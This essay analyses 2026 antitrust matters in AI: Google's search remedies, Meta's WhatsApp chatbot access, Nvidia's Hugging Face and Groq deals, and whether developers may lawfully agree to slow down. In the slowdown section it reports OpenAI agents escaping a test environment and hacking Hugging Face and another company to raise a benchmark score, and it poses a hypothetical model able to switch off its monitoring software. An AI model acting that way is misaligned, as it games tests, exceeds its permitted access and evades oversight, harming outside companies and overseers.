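One-year contracts may not be enough. Suppose searches on a phone earn Google $100 a year from adverts but would earn a rival only $50, because the rival has fewer advertisers. If the phone maker chooses whichever company pays more, Google can outbid the rival every year.

| Situation | Google could earn | Rival could earn | Likely default | Phone maker receives |
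|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments allowed | $100 | $50 | Google | Just over $50 |
| Payments allowed, and the rival can use Google's adverts | $100 | $80 | Google | Just over $80 |
| Google may not pay | $100 | $50 | Rival, if customers accept it | Up to $50 |

Google can win the auction every year, even without an exclusive contract. In the second case, access to Google's adverts makes the rival stronger, so Google has to pay the phone maker more but remains the default. In the third case, the rival has a chance of becoming the default, though the phone maker might keep Google without payment if its customers insisted on it.

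The government's legal argument rests on a 1961 case about du Pont, a chemical company that had illegally acquired shares in General Motors. A judge let du Pont keep the shares because selling them would hurt innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court overruled the judge and required a sale. The Court said judges must first find a remedy that restores competition, and may consider harm to others only when choosing among remedies that would do so.

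The government argues that Mehta refused to ban the payments because of the harm a ban might do to others, without first deciding whether his other remedies would be enough. He acknowledged that allowing payments could make those remedies less effective. The government adds that the judgment lets Google keep the extra revenue it gained by breaking the law and continue making payments that, Mehta found, discouraged Apple from building a search engine.

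Mehta had some evidence for his caution. One study suggested that a ban would greatly reduce Google's market share but leave consumers worse off, since most of them prefer Google. The government replies that the study did not measure the long-term benefits of competition. It adds that if short-term harm decided the remedy, the most entrenched monopolists would get the weakest remedies, because so many other businesses depend on them.

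The legal argument for banning Google's payments is stronger than the prediction that a ban would work. Selling its shares would end Du Pont's hold over General Motors, but nobody knows how many phone makers would replace Google if it stopped paying them. If the government wins its appeal, Mehta will have to reconsider the ban, though he could still refuse it if he finds the existing remedies sufficient. The two sides jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

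### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses. The new terms kept other AI companies from offering their assistants there, which left users with only Meta's own. Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the terms in Italy while it investigated.

The European Commission opened its own investigation. Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while the investigation continued (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta could face fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

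The order gave Meta five working days to provide free access and was the Commission's first such emergency measure since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for.

The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The order brings back the earlier terms, including free service messages.

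Meta's first argument has some force for a company like OpenAI, because ChatGPT became popular through its own website and app. A smaller assistant may depend more on a messaging service that people already use every day. The Commission has not yet established that Meta broke the law. To order access, it only had to show a serious enough case and a risk of irreparable harm. The main investigation has no deadline, so Meta may have to serve its rivals for three years before the Commission decides whether it broke the law.

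Ribera argued that AI markets develop too fast for the usual procedure, and the Google case supports her argument. The United States sued Google over search in 2020, and rivals might not receive user data until 2027. An emergency order is most suitable when a company has just withdrawn access, as Meta did, because an authority can restore the old terms. Judge Mehta could not do this in the Google case because Google had never shared its user data in this way.

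### The price and quality of access

A right of access is of little use if the price is too high or the product is poor. Meta's fee illustrates the first problem, and Google's European search data illustrates the second. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share some search data with rivals, and Google began offering a dataset for sale in March 2024. The dataset contained only a few details about each search, and almost nobody bought it, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*.

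Rare searches are especially useful to a small search engine because it sees few of them. They are also the most likely to identify someone, for example when a person searches for their own name and illness. A company that deletes nearly all of them from the data it must share protects privacy but also protects itself from competition, and outsiders can't easily tell which aim matters more to the company.

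In July 2026 the EU specified in more detail how Google must open its services to OpenAI, other AI companies and search engines (Gulf Times, *Google required to open up to AI, search engine rivals*, 2026). The European Commission requires Google to remove details such as usernames, internet addresses and search times from the search data, so that the data become a "haystack" of unconnected queries. The US plaintiffs must also weigh privacy against the usefulness of the data, and their committee has to do so with information that comes mostly from Google.

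### Access compared with separation

An access remedy avoids the main practical objection to selling Chrome, which is that Google's products depend on shared systems that also keep them secure. Google keeps its money, staff and chips, and Meta keeps WhatsApp, so neither order takes away much of the capacity that the companies' AI safety work might need. However, sharing user data creates a security risk.

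The drawback of access orders is that they require continuous supervision. *Designing the Technical Committee*, a blueprint from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, treats the committee as a key part of the search remedies. The first year has shown why the committee's design matters, because it depends on Google for money and documents, and Google has a reason to dispute both.

Google also still gains when a rival does badly, so the judgment sets separate rules on speed, reliability, price and the use of rivals' queries to try to keep Google from undermining them. Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both Google cases, complains that the judges left Google its "dangerous competitive weapons" (Vaheesan 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*).

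A sale of Chrome would not have solved this problem either, because Google Search would still have competed with Heron and had no reason to share its data. The plaintiffs therefore asked for data sharing as well as the sale. Separate ownership also does not prevent exclusive deals. Google does not own Apple or Mozilla, and its contracts with them were at the centre of the case.

Separation would fit the WhatsApp case better. An independent WhatsApp would have no chatbot of its own to protect and would probably welcome any that attracted users or paid a reasonable fee. But it might also sell exclusive access to the highest bidder, as browser makers did with search. Lawmakers who wanted to keep WhatsApp open would need a non-discrimination rule even after a breakup.

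Access remedies can succeed without displacing the leading company. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* argues that new suppliers of web indexes and search adverts could let smaller companies compete even if Google remained the market leader, provided the committee and the courts implement the judgment well. This would limit Google's power, but some of the benefit would go to companies that are already very powerful, since OpenAI and Microsoft are among the most likely to qualify.

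The search remedy also depends on rivals building a good index of their own before the judgment expires in 2032, so that they can carry on without Google's help. A company that has not won enough users by then to pay for an index will lose its supply of results, and Google will have no duty to replace it.

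## Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face and control of chips

The Google and WhatsApp orders give AI companies better access to data and users, but these companies also need chips, and Nvidia supplies most of them. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models. The purchase has not closed, so an authority could still keep the two businesses separate without having to break up a merged company.

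### Nvidia's hold on AI chips

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally designed for video games. Estimates from 2024 put Nvidia's share of the most advanced AI chips at 80–95%. In December 2024 the European Commission found that Nvidia had a "dominant position" in the world market for data-centre GPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *European Commission approves Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai*. Euronews' November 2026 company profile, *Nvidia*, says the company still powers most of the world's data centres.

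Nvidia's exact share today depends on how one defines the market. Google's and Amazon's accelerators are not GPUs, so a count of GPUs leaves out some of Nvidia's strongest competition. Nvidia would probably ask a court to include those accelerators in the market.

Nvidia also owns CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its GPUs. Most AI developers write little CUDA code. They use free tools such as PyTorch, which run code that Nvidia and others have spent almost twenty years tuning for Nvidia's chips. A developer that switches to AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, may have to replace some of this code, check that the model still gives the same answers and recover any lost speed.

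The French competition authority has been investigating CUDA, according to a submission that the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024) made to the European Commission about Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July that the authority had almost finished investigating Nvidia.

The cost of switching to another company's chips matters much less to a large developer than to a start-up. If those chips cost 20% less, a developer that spends $5 billion a year on chips would save $1 billion, enough to pay hundreds of engineers to make the switch. A start-up that spends $500,000 a year would save $100,000, which might not cover one engineer's salary.

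The largest developers have therefore gone furthest in using alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Google trains Gemini on its own chips. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's chips, and Amazon said the same month that nearly half a million of its own chips were running in a project for Anthropic. AMD has deals worth billions of dollars with several AI laboratories and cloud companies. Small developers have fewer alternatives, and many depend on Hugging Face.

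### What Nvidia would gain

People who train open models upload them to Hugging Face, where others download them or pay a cloud company to run them. NVIDIA says in its announcement that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Hugging Face also maintains free software that loads a model in a few lines of code and works with several companies' chips.

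Estrada (2026) puts Hugging Face's revenue at about $150 million a year, so Nvidia is paying about 86 times revenue. Of the $12.93 billion price, about $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to keeping employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

A rough calculation shows how Nvidia could justify this price. Suppose it wants a return of 8% a year, or about $1.03 billion, and keeps 60 cents of every extra dollar of chip sales (the 8% and the 60 cents are invented). Even if all of Hugging Face's revenue were profit, Nvidia would need about $1.5 billion a year in extra chip sales to earn that return. That is less than 1% of its annual revenue, which exceeds $200 billion.

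Nvidia could win those sales without banning other chips, by steering developers towards its own. Hugging Face's engineers have to adapt their software to each type of chip. If a popular new model worked on Nvidia's chips immediately but on AMD's only six weeks later, many developers would choose Nvidia. The site could also list services that use Nvidia's chips above others, or make those chips the default. Nvidia might also learn early which models were becoming popular, which would help it design its own models and chips.

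But Nvidia could also earn the money without favouring itself. People who run open models mostly use Nvidia's chips, whereas Gemini runs on Google's chips and Claude runs partly on Google's and Amazon's. Making open models more popular is therefore likely to increase Nvidia's sales. The high price shows that Nvidia expects a benefit beyond Hugging Face's own revenue, but not that it plans to exclude anyone.

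Developers could also leave Hugging Face, since open models are files that their owners can upload elsewhere, and AMD, Google and Amazon have enough money to support a competing site. But developers upload their models where other people will find them, so the 18 million users would have to move at once, which would be difficult.

Hugging Face once turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued the company at $7 billion, according to Parsers VC's *Hugging Face Prioritizes Openness, Rejects Nvidia's $500M Bid*. Its leaders seemed to think that Nvidia's money threatened the company's neutrality. Nvidia says that this time Hugging Face's chief executive approached it.

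### A promise of neutrality

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will remain open to every model developer, cloud company and chipmaker. Its announcement says that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face". MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this promise will become the central issue in the antitrust reviews.

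The promise rules out crude exclusion but allows most subtler kinds of steering. An authority could turn it into an access remedy by making it binding and more specific, for example with the terms in the last column.

| Subject | Nvidia's promise | What it leaves open | Possible binding term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips | Not compulsory | Whether they are the default | Equal prominence for other chips |
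| Rival chips | Continued support | How soon and how well they work | Equal testing and release dates, if the rival supplies hardware and technical help |
| Other developers' models | Continued support | How the site ranks them | Ranking rules that ignore who made a model |
| Confidential data | None | What Nvidia's staff can see | No access for its chip and model teams |
| Enforcement | None | Whether Nvidia can change its mind | A fixed term, a monitor and a complaints procedure |

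These terms would need an exception letting Hugging Face quickly remove malicious files and illegal models. They would also be hard to police, because if a model ran badly on AMD's chips, the monitor would have to find out whether Hugging Face had neglected those chips or AMD's software was at fault.

### The inquiry in Washington and the complaints in Europe

US Justice Department officials are asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says these questions run alongside an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

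The wider investigation covers two other software companies that Nvidia has bought. SchedMD makes open-source software that schedules jobs on supercomputers, and Run:ai makes software that divides GPUs among users. With Hugging Face, Nvidia would own another tool that developers use between their models and their chips. According to 鲍's Chinese-language summary of Reuters' reporting, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials are also examining whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment. Such offers could be illegal tying, and a conduct remedy could ban them whatever happens to Hugging Face.

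In Europe, ten civil society groups have asked competition authorities to investigate the purchase. Bologa quotes their warning that Europe could reduce its dependence on other companies' models but become dependent on Nvidia's chips. The complaint matters especially in France because Hugging Face's founders are French and half its employees work in Paris (Euronews, *Could Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty*, 2026).

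### Block, bind or clear

The Justice Department can seek to block the purchase, negotiate binding commitments, or allow it. The European Commission has the same choices if it has the power to review the deal.

Prohibiting the purchase would be much easier than carrying out the sale of Chrome. Hugging Face already runs as a separate company, so nobody would have to disentangle its systems or find a buyer. It would lose Nvidia's help, which Nvidia says would improve the site's reliability, safety and tools for evaluating models. But Hugging Face might get money or computing power elsewhere, and Nvidia could still contribute as a partner.

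Proving harm is harder, because Nvidia and Hugging Face mostly do different things. A September 2026 EU ruling may help. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the Commission's ban on the hotel-booking company Booking's purchase of eTraveli, which sells flights. Schrepel (2026), in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, explains that Booking had 60–70% of the European market for online hotel agencies. Even a tiny increase in that share could be unlawful if it helped keep a weak market as it was. Booking had offered to show customers some of its rivals' hotel offers, but the Commission thought this inadequate. Schrepel warns that the court kept its reasoning narrow and that Booking can still appeal.

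The European Commission, however, cleared Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai in December 2024. It concluded that Nvidia had "neither the technical ability nor the incentive" to make its GPUs work badly with competing software, and that customers had enough alternatives to Run:ai. In *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*, the Open Markets Institute criticised the decision and called for structural remedies or prohibitions in such cases.

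The Commission's Run:ai decision gives Nvidia only limited support, because Run:ai had no significant position in its market, while Hugging Face is the leading site of its kind. In Run:ai, the Commission asked whether Nvidia would make its chips incompatible with rival software, but for Hugging Face it would have to ask whether Nvidia would make popular software work worse with rival chips.

### The EU thresholds and the Run:ai case

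The Commission may not have the power to review the purchase, because the EU's merger tests are based on turnover and not on the price paid. Hugging Face's turnover is only about €130 million a year worldwide, well below the €250 million in the EU that the main test requires. It almost certainly falls short of the alternative test too, which requires the smaller company to have turnover of more than €100 million in the EU, including more than €25 million in each of three member states.

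The Commission used to get around this problem with Article 22 of the EU's merger law, which lets member states refer deals to it. It accepted referrals even from countries that could not review the deal themselves. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition* explains that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ended this practice in September 2024.

Run:ai's revenue was negligible, but Italy's competition authority can "call in" some deals below the usual thresholds if they pose a concrete risk to competition. It called in this deal and then referred it to the Commission. Weil's *Catch me if you can* identifies this as the first referral the Commission accepted after the court's ruling.

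Nvidia sued in January 2025, even though the Commission had cleared the purchase. It argues that Italy's power is "loosely defined" and discretionary, so a company cannot know in advance whether it faces a review (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025). It also says that Italy made its request too late. The Commission has a reasonable answer to the first argument, since Italy, unlike the countries in the 2024 case, had the power to review the deal under its own law, but Nvidia's complaint about uncertainty is fair.

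The General Court heard the case in March 2026 and is due to rule on 16 December. A win for Nvidia would not affect the Run:ai purchase but could further limit the Commission's merger powers (Foo, 2025, *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai*). That could make it harder for a country with a call-in power to refer the Hugging Face deal to the Commission.

Regulators would probably still have other ways to challenge the purchase. Germany can review purchases above €400 million, and Austria those above €200 million, if the target does enough business in the country. Companies know these thresholds in advance, so Nvidia's argument about uncertainty would be weaker against a referral from either country. The Court of Justice also ruled in 2023 that national authorities can treat a completed purchase by a dominant company as an abuse of its position. An authority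 relying on that ruling would have to act after the businesses had begun to merge, when separating them is harder.

### Groq and the senators' letter

In December 2025 Nvidia announced its largest deal on record, saying it would pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a start-up that designed chips for inference (running models after training). Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, moved to Nvidia along with Groq's president and other staff. The deal was not formally an acquisition. US rules generally treat an exclusive patent licence as an asset purchase, which a company may have to report, but they do not treat a non-exclusive licence that way.

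This was a reverse acqui-hire, like Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which Britain treated as a merger. In a letter published in February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal called such deals "de facto mergers" and asked the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law (Senator Warren's office, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had said in January that the agency would look into these deals.

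The senators cite a regulation that requires the agencies to disregard any device companies use to avoid notifying a merger, and to judge the deal by its substance. The agencies would have to show that the companies structured the deal to avoid notification. Nvidia could say that it wanted Groq's engineers and designs but not the rest of the company. The regulation also covers only the duty to notify. Breaching that duty can lead to fines, but to undo the deal the agencies would have to prove harm to competition.

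Groq looks like a stronger case than Inflection, whose chatbot few people used, because Groq made an alternative to Nvidia's chips. The letter cites a McKinsey forecast that inference will make up more than half of AI computing by 2030. By September 2026 the Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review. It has also asked whether Nvidia used its supply of scarce chips to make customers buy Groq processors.

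A remedy would now be difficult to design. A judge cannot order engineers to return to Groq, and Groq can already license its original technology to others. The judge could require Nvidia to license its improvements or forbid it from tying Groq processors to its other chips, but neither order would restore an independent competitor.

The letter also describes what happened to Scale AI, which prepares training data, after Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of it and hired its chief executive. Scale's largest customer, Google, left, as did several others, because they saw Scale as part of a competitor. Scale soon laid off 200 employees. Hugging Face could lose AMD's or Google's cooperation in the same way, which would limit Nvidia's ability to exploit the site but also leave developers without a neutral place to share models.

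### Stakes in the companies that buy its chips

Nvidia owns shares in several of its customers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia already backs Reflection AI, which develops open models, and is discussing taking it over or investing more in it.

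The AI Now Institute has suggested that policymakers bar chip designers from investing in AI developers, which would end these stakes. One argument for a ban is that Nvidia could give priority to the developers it has invested in during a chip shortage. As a shareholder, it might also learn when a developer planned to switch to Google's or Amazon's chips. And an investment can work like a discount that a smaller chipmaker cannot afford to match.

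Suppose a developer can buy the chips it needs from Nvidia for $10 billion or from AMD for $8.5 billion. Nvidia offers to buy $2 billion of the developer's shares if it chooses Nvidia. The developer would then spend only $8 billion of its own cash, which may persuade it if it is short of money, even though it gives up the shares. But if another investor would pay the same for those shares, the developer could sell them to that investor, buy AMD's chips and spend only $6.5 billion of its own cash. Nvidia's offer therefore distorts the choice mainly when developers cannot raise money elsewhere, which is also when a ban on such offers would hurt them most.

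So far, Nvidia's funding does not appear to tie the leading developers to its chips. Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy AMD's chips and received the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD. AI Now's ban would not cover that deal, in which the customer gets shares in the chipmaker. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want many developers, since each one buys chips. The hyperscalers, by contrast, sell models that compete with those of the developers they fund.

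These arguments are weaker for a young company such as Reflection AI, which has fewer alternatives and less bargaining power. A narrower rule could let Nvidia invest but forbid it from making its funding or chip supply conditional on exclusivity. The rule could also prevent Nvidia from getting information about rivals' chips.

### The precedent of Arm

Nvidia has tried before to buy a company on which its rivals depend. In 2020 it agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to much of the chip industry. Nvidia offered commitments about how it would treat Arm's other customers, but Britain's CMA concluded in 2021 that they would not resolve its competition concerns. That December the FTC sued to block the purchase, and Nvidia abandoned it in February 2022.

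The Arm deal raised much the same concern as the Hugging Face deal, but Arm's customers were more exposed. A chip company that has built its products on Arm's designs needs years to replace those designs, while a developer can copy an open model to another website in an afternoon. The chip company may also have to show Arm its confidential plans. An authority might therefore accept binding commitments for Hugging Face that it would have refused for Arm.

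Arm stayed independent but is no longer neutral, because it now competes in data-centre chips with companies that license its designs. The FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm is using its control over those designs to gain an advantage, as Bologa notes. Merger control could stop Nvidia from buying Arm, but it does not apply when Arm builds its own chip business. A ban on the Hugging Face deal would have the same limit, because an independent Hugging Face could still sell Nvidia the best position on its site.

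## Whether antitrust law stops AI firms from agreeing to slow down

Antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", which include price-fixing and might include a promise between AI developers to hold back their models. In 2026 the heads of several leading developers said publicly that the industry should slow down so that safety work could catch up. Six days after the most prominent of these calls, some of their customers sued them for conspiring.

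### The calls for a slowdown

On 4 June Anthropic published the Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that could design and train their own successors. It reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company put into use, and that each engineer was producing about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In February the company had dropped a commitment to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous work when it lacked a significant lead, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026).

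On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and at least one other company to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, staff at the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

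The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, since no company or country could easily do so alone. It did not ask any company to slow down, as Nolan notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

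By September the appeals were more direct. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the developers to work together on pacing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On 12 September Amodei urged the whole industry, in an essay, to slow down together. Altman and Elon Musk backed the call the same day (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

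Amodei, aware of the antitrust problem, asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to give them a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes this exemption as broad. In mid-September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add an exemption to a defense bill.

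The lawsuit followed on 18 September. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competition.

### What the companies agreed

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought the case against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies' agreement began to take shape with the July statement and was largely made on 12 September, when the other three leaders endorsed Amodei's proposals. They argue that slower progress would make a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged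 agreement as public.

Press accounts of the 12 September exchange mention no limit on training, no start date and no way to check who had slowed down. Amodei's rivals said they supported his proposals. Altman's reply helps the plaintiffs most, because he said OpenAI could begin "the work of providing this confidence" without a new law or a waiver of the antitrust rules. He may have meant only that each company could start proving its own models safe.

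An illegal agreement can be informal, but a plaintiff needs more than similar behaviour. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint by telephone and internet customers who said the Baby Bells had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The customers pointed out that none of the companies had expanded, and quoted one chief executive's public remark that doing so would not be right. The Court required facts that suggested an actual agreement, since each company might have had its own reasons not to expand. The AI subscribers have somewhat better evidence, because four company leaders publicly took the same position on one day. But a judge could read the leaders' exchange as support for an idea that still needed the government's help.

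The July statement is harder to use against the companies because, under a doctrine the Supreme Court established in a 1961 case about railroads, competitors can jointly ask the government to act, even if the action would reduce competition. The subscribers accept this and do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, or to any company slowing down by itself.

Subscribers also have to show that they were harmed. If the companies carried on as before, nobody's subscription lost value. If they did slow down, a subscriber has to show that the agreement caused the slowdown, rather than, say, a shortage of chips or one company's own caution.

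The case was at an early stage when the press last reported on it. By early December, no ruling had become public on whether it can proceed or whether the four can represent other subscribers.

Firms risk FTC action as well as private suits. The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it alleged that the chief executive of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, had used a call with investors to invite the company's only major rival to stop a price war. A cautious lawyer might prefer that a chief executive not publish an essay about safety, even though such an essay is very different from a pricing proposal.

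### The two legal tests

US courts judge most agreements between companies under the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm, usually by proving that the companies have market power. The companies can then show that the agreement helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

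Some agreements are automatically illegal, or "illegal per se". When a court finds price-fixing, it does not consider whether the prices were reasonable or whether the companies meant well. Agreements between competitors to limit output are normally illegal per se too, and a joint pause in developing and releasing AI models looks like such an agreement.

Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, quotes the Supreme Court's remark in a 1984 case that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se. The case concerned a limit on televised college football games. The Court applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule because it found that a sports league cannot exist without some agreements between rivals, but it still struck down the limit. AI developers could argue that an agreement to slow down is also too unusual to be condemned automatically. Courts tend to reserve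 the per se rule for arrangements they know well from earlier cases, and nobody has litigated a safety pause.

Proving that an agreement to slow down protects the public might not help AI firms much in court, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' association barred its members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, calling the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

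The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, assuming that it improves quality and safety as well as price. A judge cannot reopen that decision for one industry. An exception for dangerous products would nearly repeal the Act, because so many industries make them. Under the rule of reason, courts therefore count only benefits to competition.

Safety can still enter the analysis indirectly. Customers cannot easily tell whether a model is safe, so an agreement to give them reliable information may help them choose and lead developers to compete on safety. The ruling excludes the argument that customers are better off when companies compete less.

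Felstead suggests that a court might treat frontier AI more leniently because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developer. But a badly designed bridge also endangers people who did not hire its engineer. AI developers would have to persuade judges that a much larger risk justifies a different rule, and the 1978 ruling offers little support for that argument.

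### Three possible agreements

Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can switch off the software that monitors it, so it warns its rivals and sends them the test that exposed the problem. Each rival can then fix its own model and release it whenever it likes. A court would almost certainly judge this sharing of test results under the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good defence.

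The risk is that rivals could use a full set of scores for an unreleased model to work out how capable it is and how soon it might appear. A rival that learned it was comfortably ahead might delay its own release or raise its prices. The developers could reduce this risk by sharing the test and the fault but not the general scores, or by sending everything through an independent body.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. Commercial secrecy could explain this equally well.

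Suppose AI developers adopt a common safety standard that specifies how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and which score counts as a failure. If they publish the standard and each company decides for itself whether to release a model that fails, the agreement is probably lawful under the rule of reason. If they promise one another not to release such a model, they have agreed to limit output, though only for models that fail.

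Companies can also use a standard to exclude a competitor. In the early 1980s makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American fire-safety code. They argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, and recruited 230 people to join the organisation that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to approve plastic lost by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a verdict against one of the steel companies stand. Large AI developers could similarly choose a test that costs $50 million to run, which a start-up could not afford.

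Under a **joint cap on training**, the developers agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power until they have solved some safety problem. This carries the most legal risk of the three because it directly limits how much they can improve their products.

The Justice Department has treated agreements to hold back research as illegal before, so the companies may not be able to defend a cap by arguing that it restricts research and not sales. In 1969 the department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution, and they settled within the year without admitting it. The public wanted faster progress on pollution control, whereas an AI slowdown is supposed to protect the public, but the Sherman Act does not distinguish between agreements to slow harmful innovation and those to slow useful innovation.

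The risk depends partly on how a pause works. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop developing similar models. Work would resume once the developers had dealt with the danger. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

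Felstead compares versions of this scheme. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the developers sign a contract with each other, they risk automatic condemnation. A version in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, are also the best evidence that the companies agreed to it.

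The companies' market share would also hurt their defense. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of business spending on API access in 2025, so a plaintiff could easily show that a cap agreed by all three affected the market. A cap agreed by two small developers would carry less legal risk, but it would do almost nothing to improve safety.

### Legal protection for cooperation

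Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate about a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). American law offers several kinds of protection, but most do not cover a cap on training.

| Route | Protection | Main gap | Could it cover a training cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research joint venture | Rule of reason; ordinary instead of triple damages if the companies notify the agencies | Excludes limits on output | No |
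| Letter or guidance from the agencies | Shows how federal enforcers would treat a plan | Customers and states can still sue | Only against federal enforcers |
| Standards body | Similar limits on liability for the body itself | Does not protect the companies taking part | No |
| Voluntary agreement sponsored by the president | A defence in antitrust cases | Needs the administration's approval | Possibly |
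| Law requiring a cap | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it | Yes |

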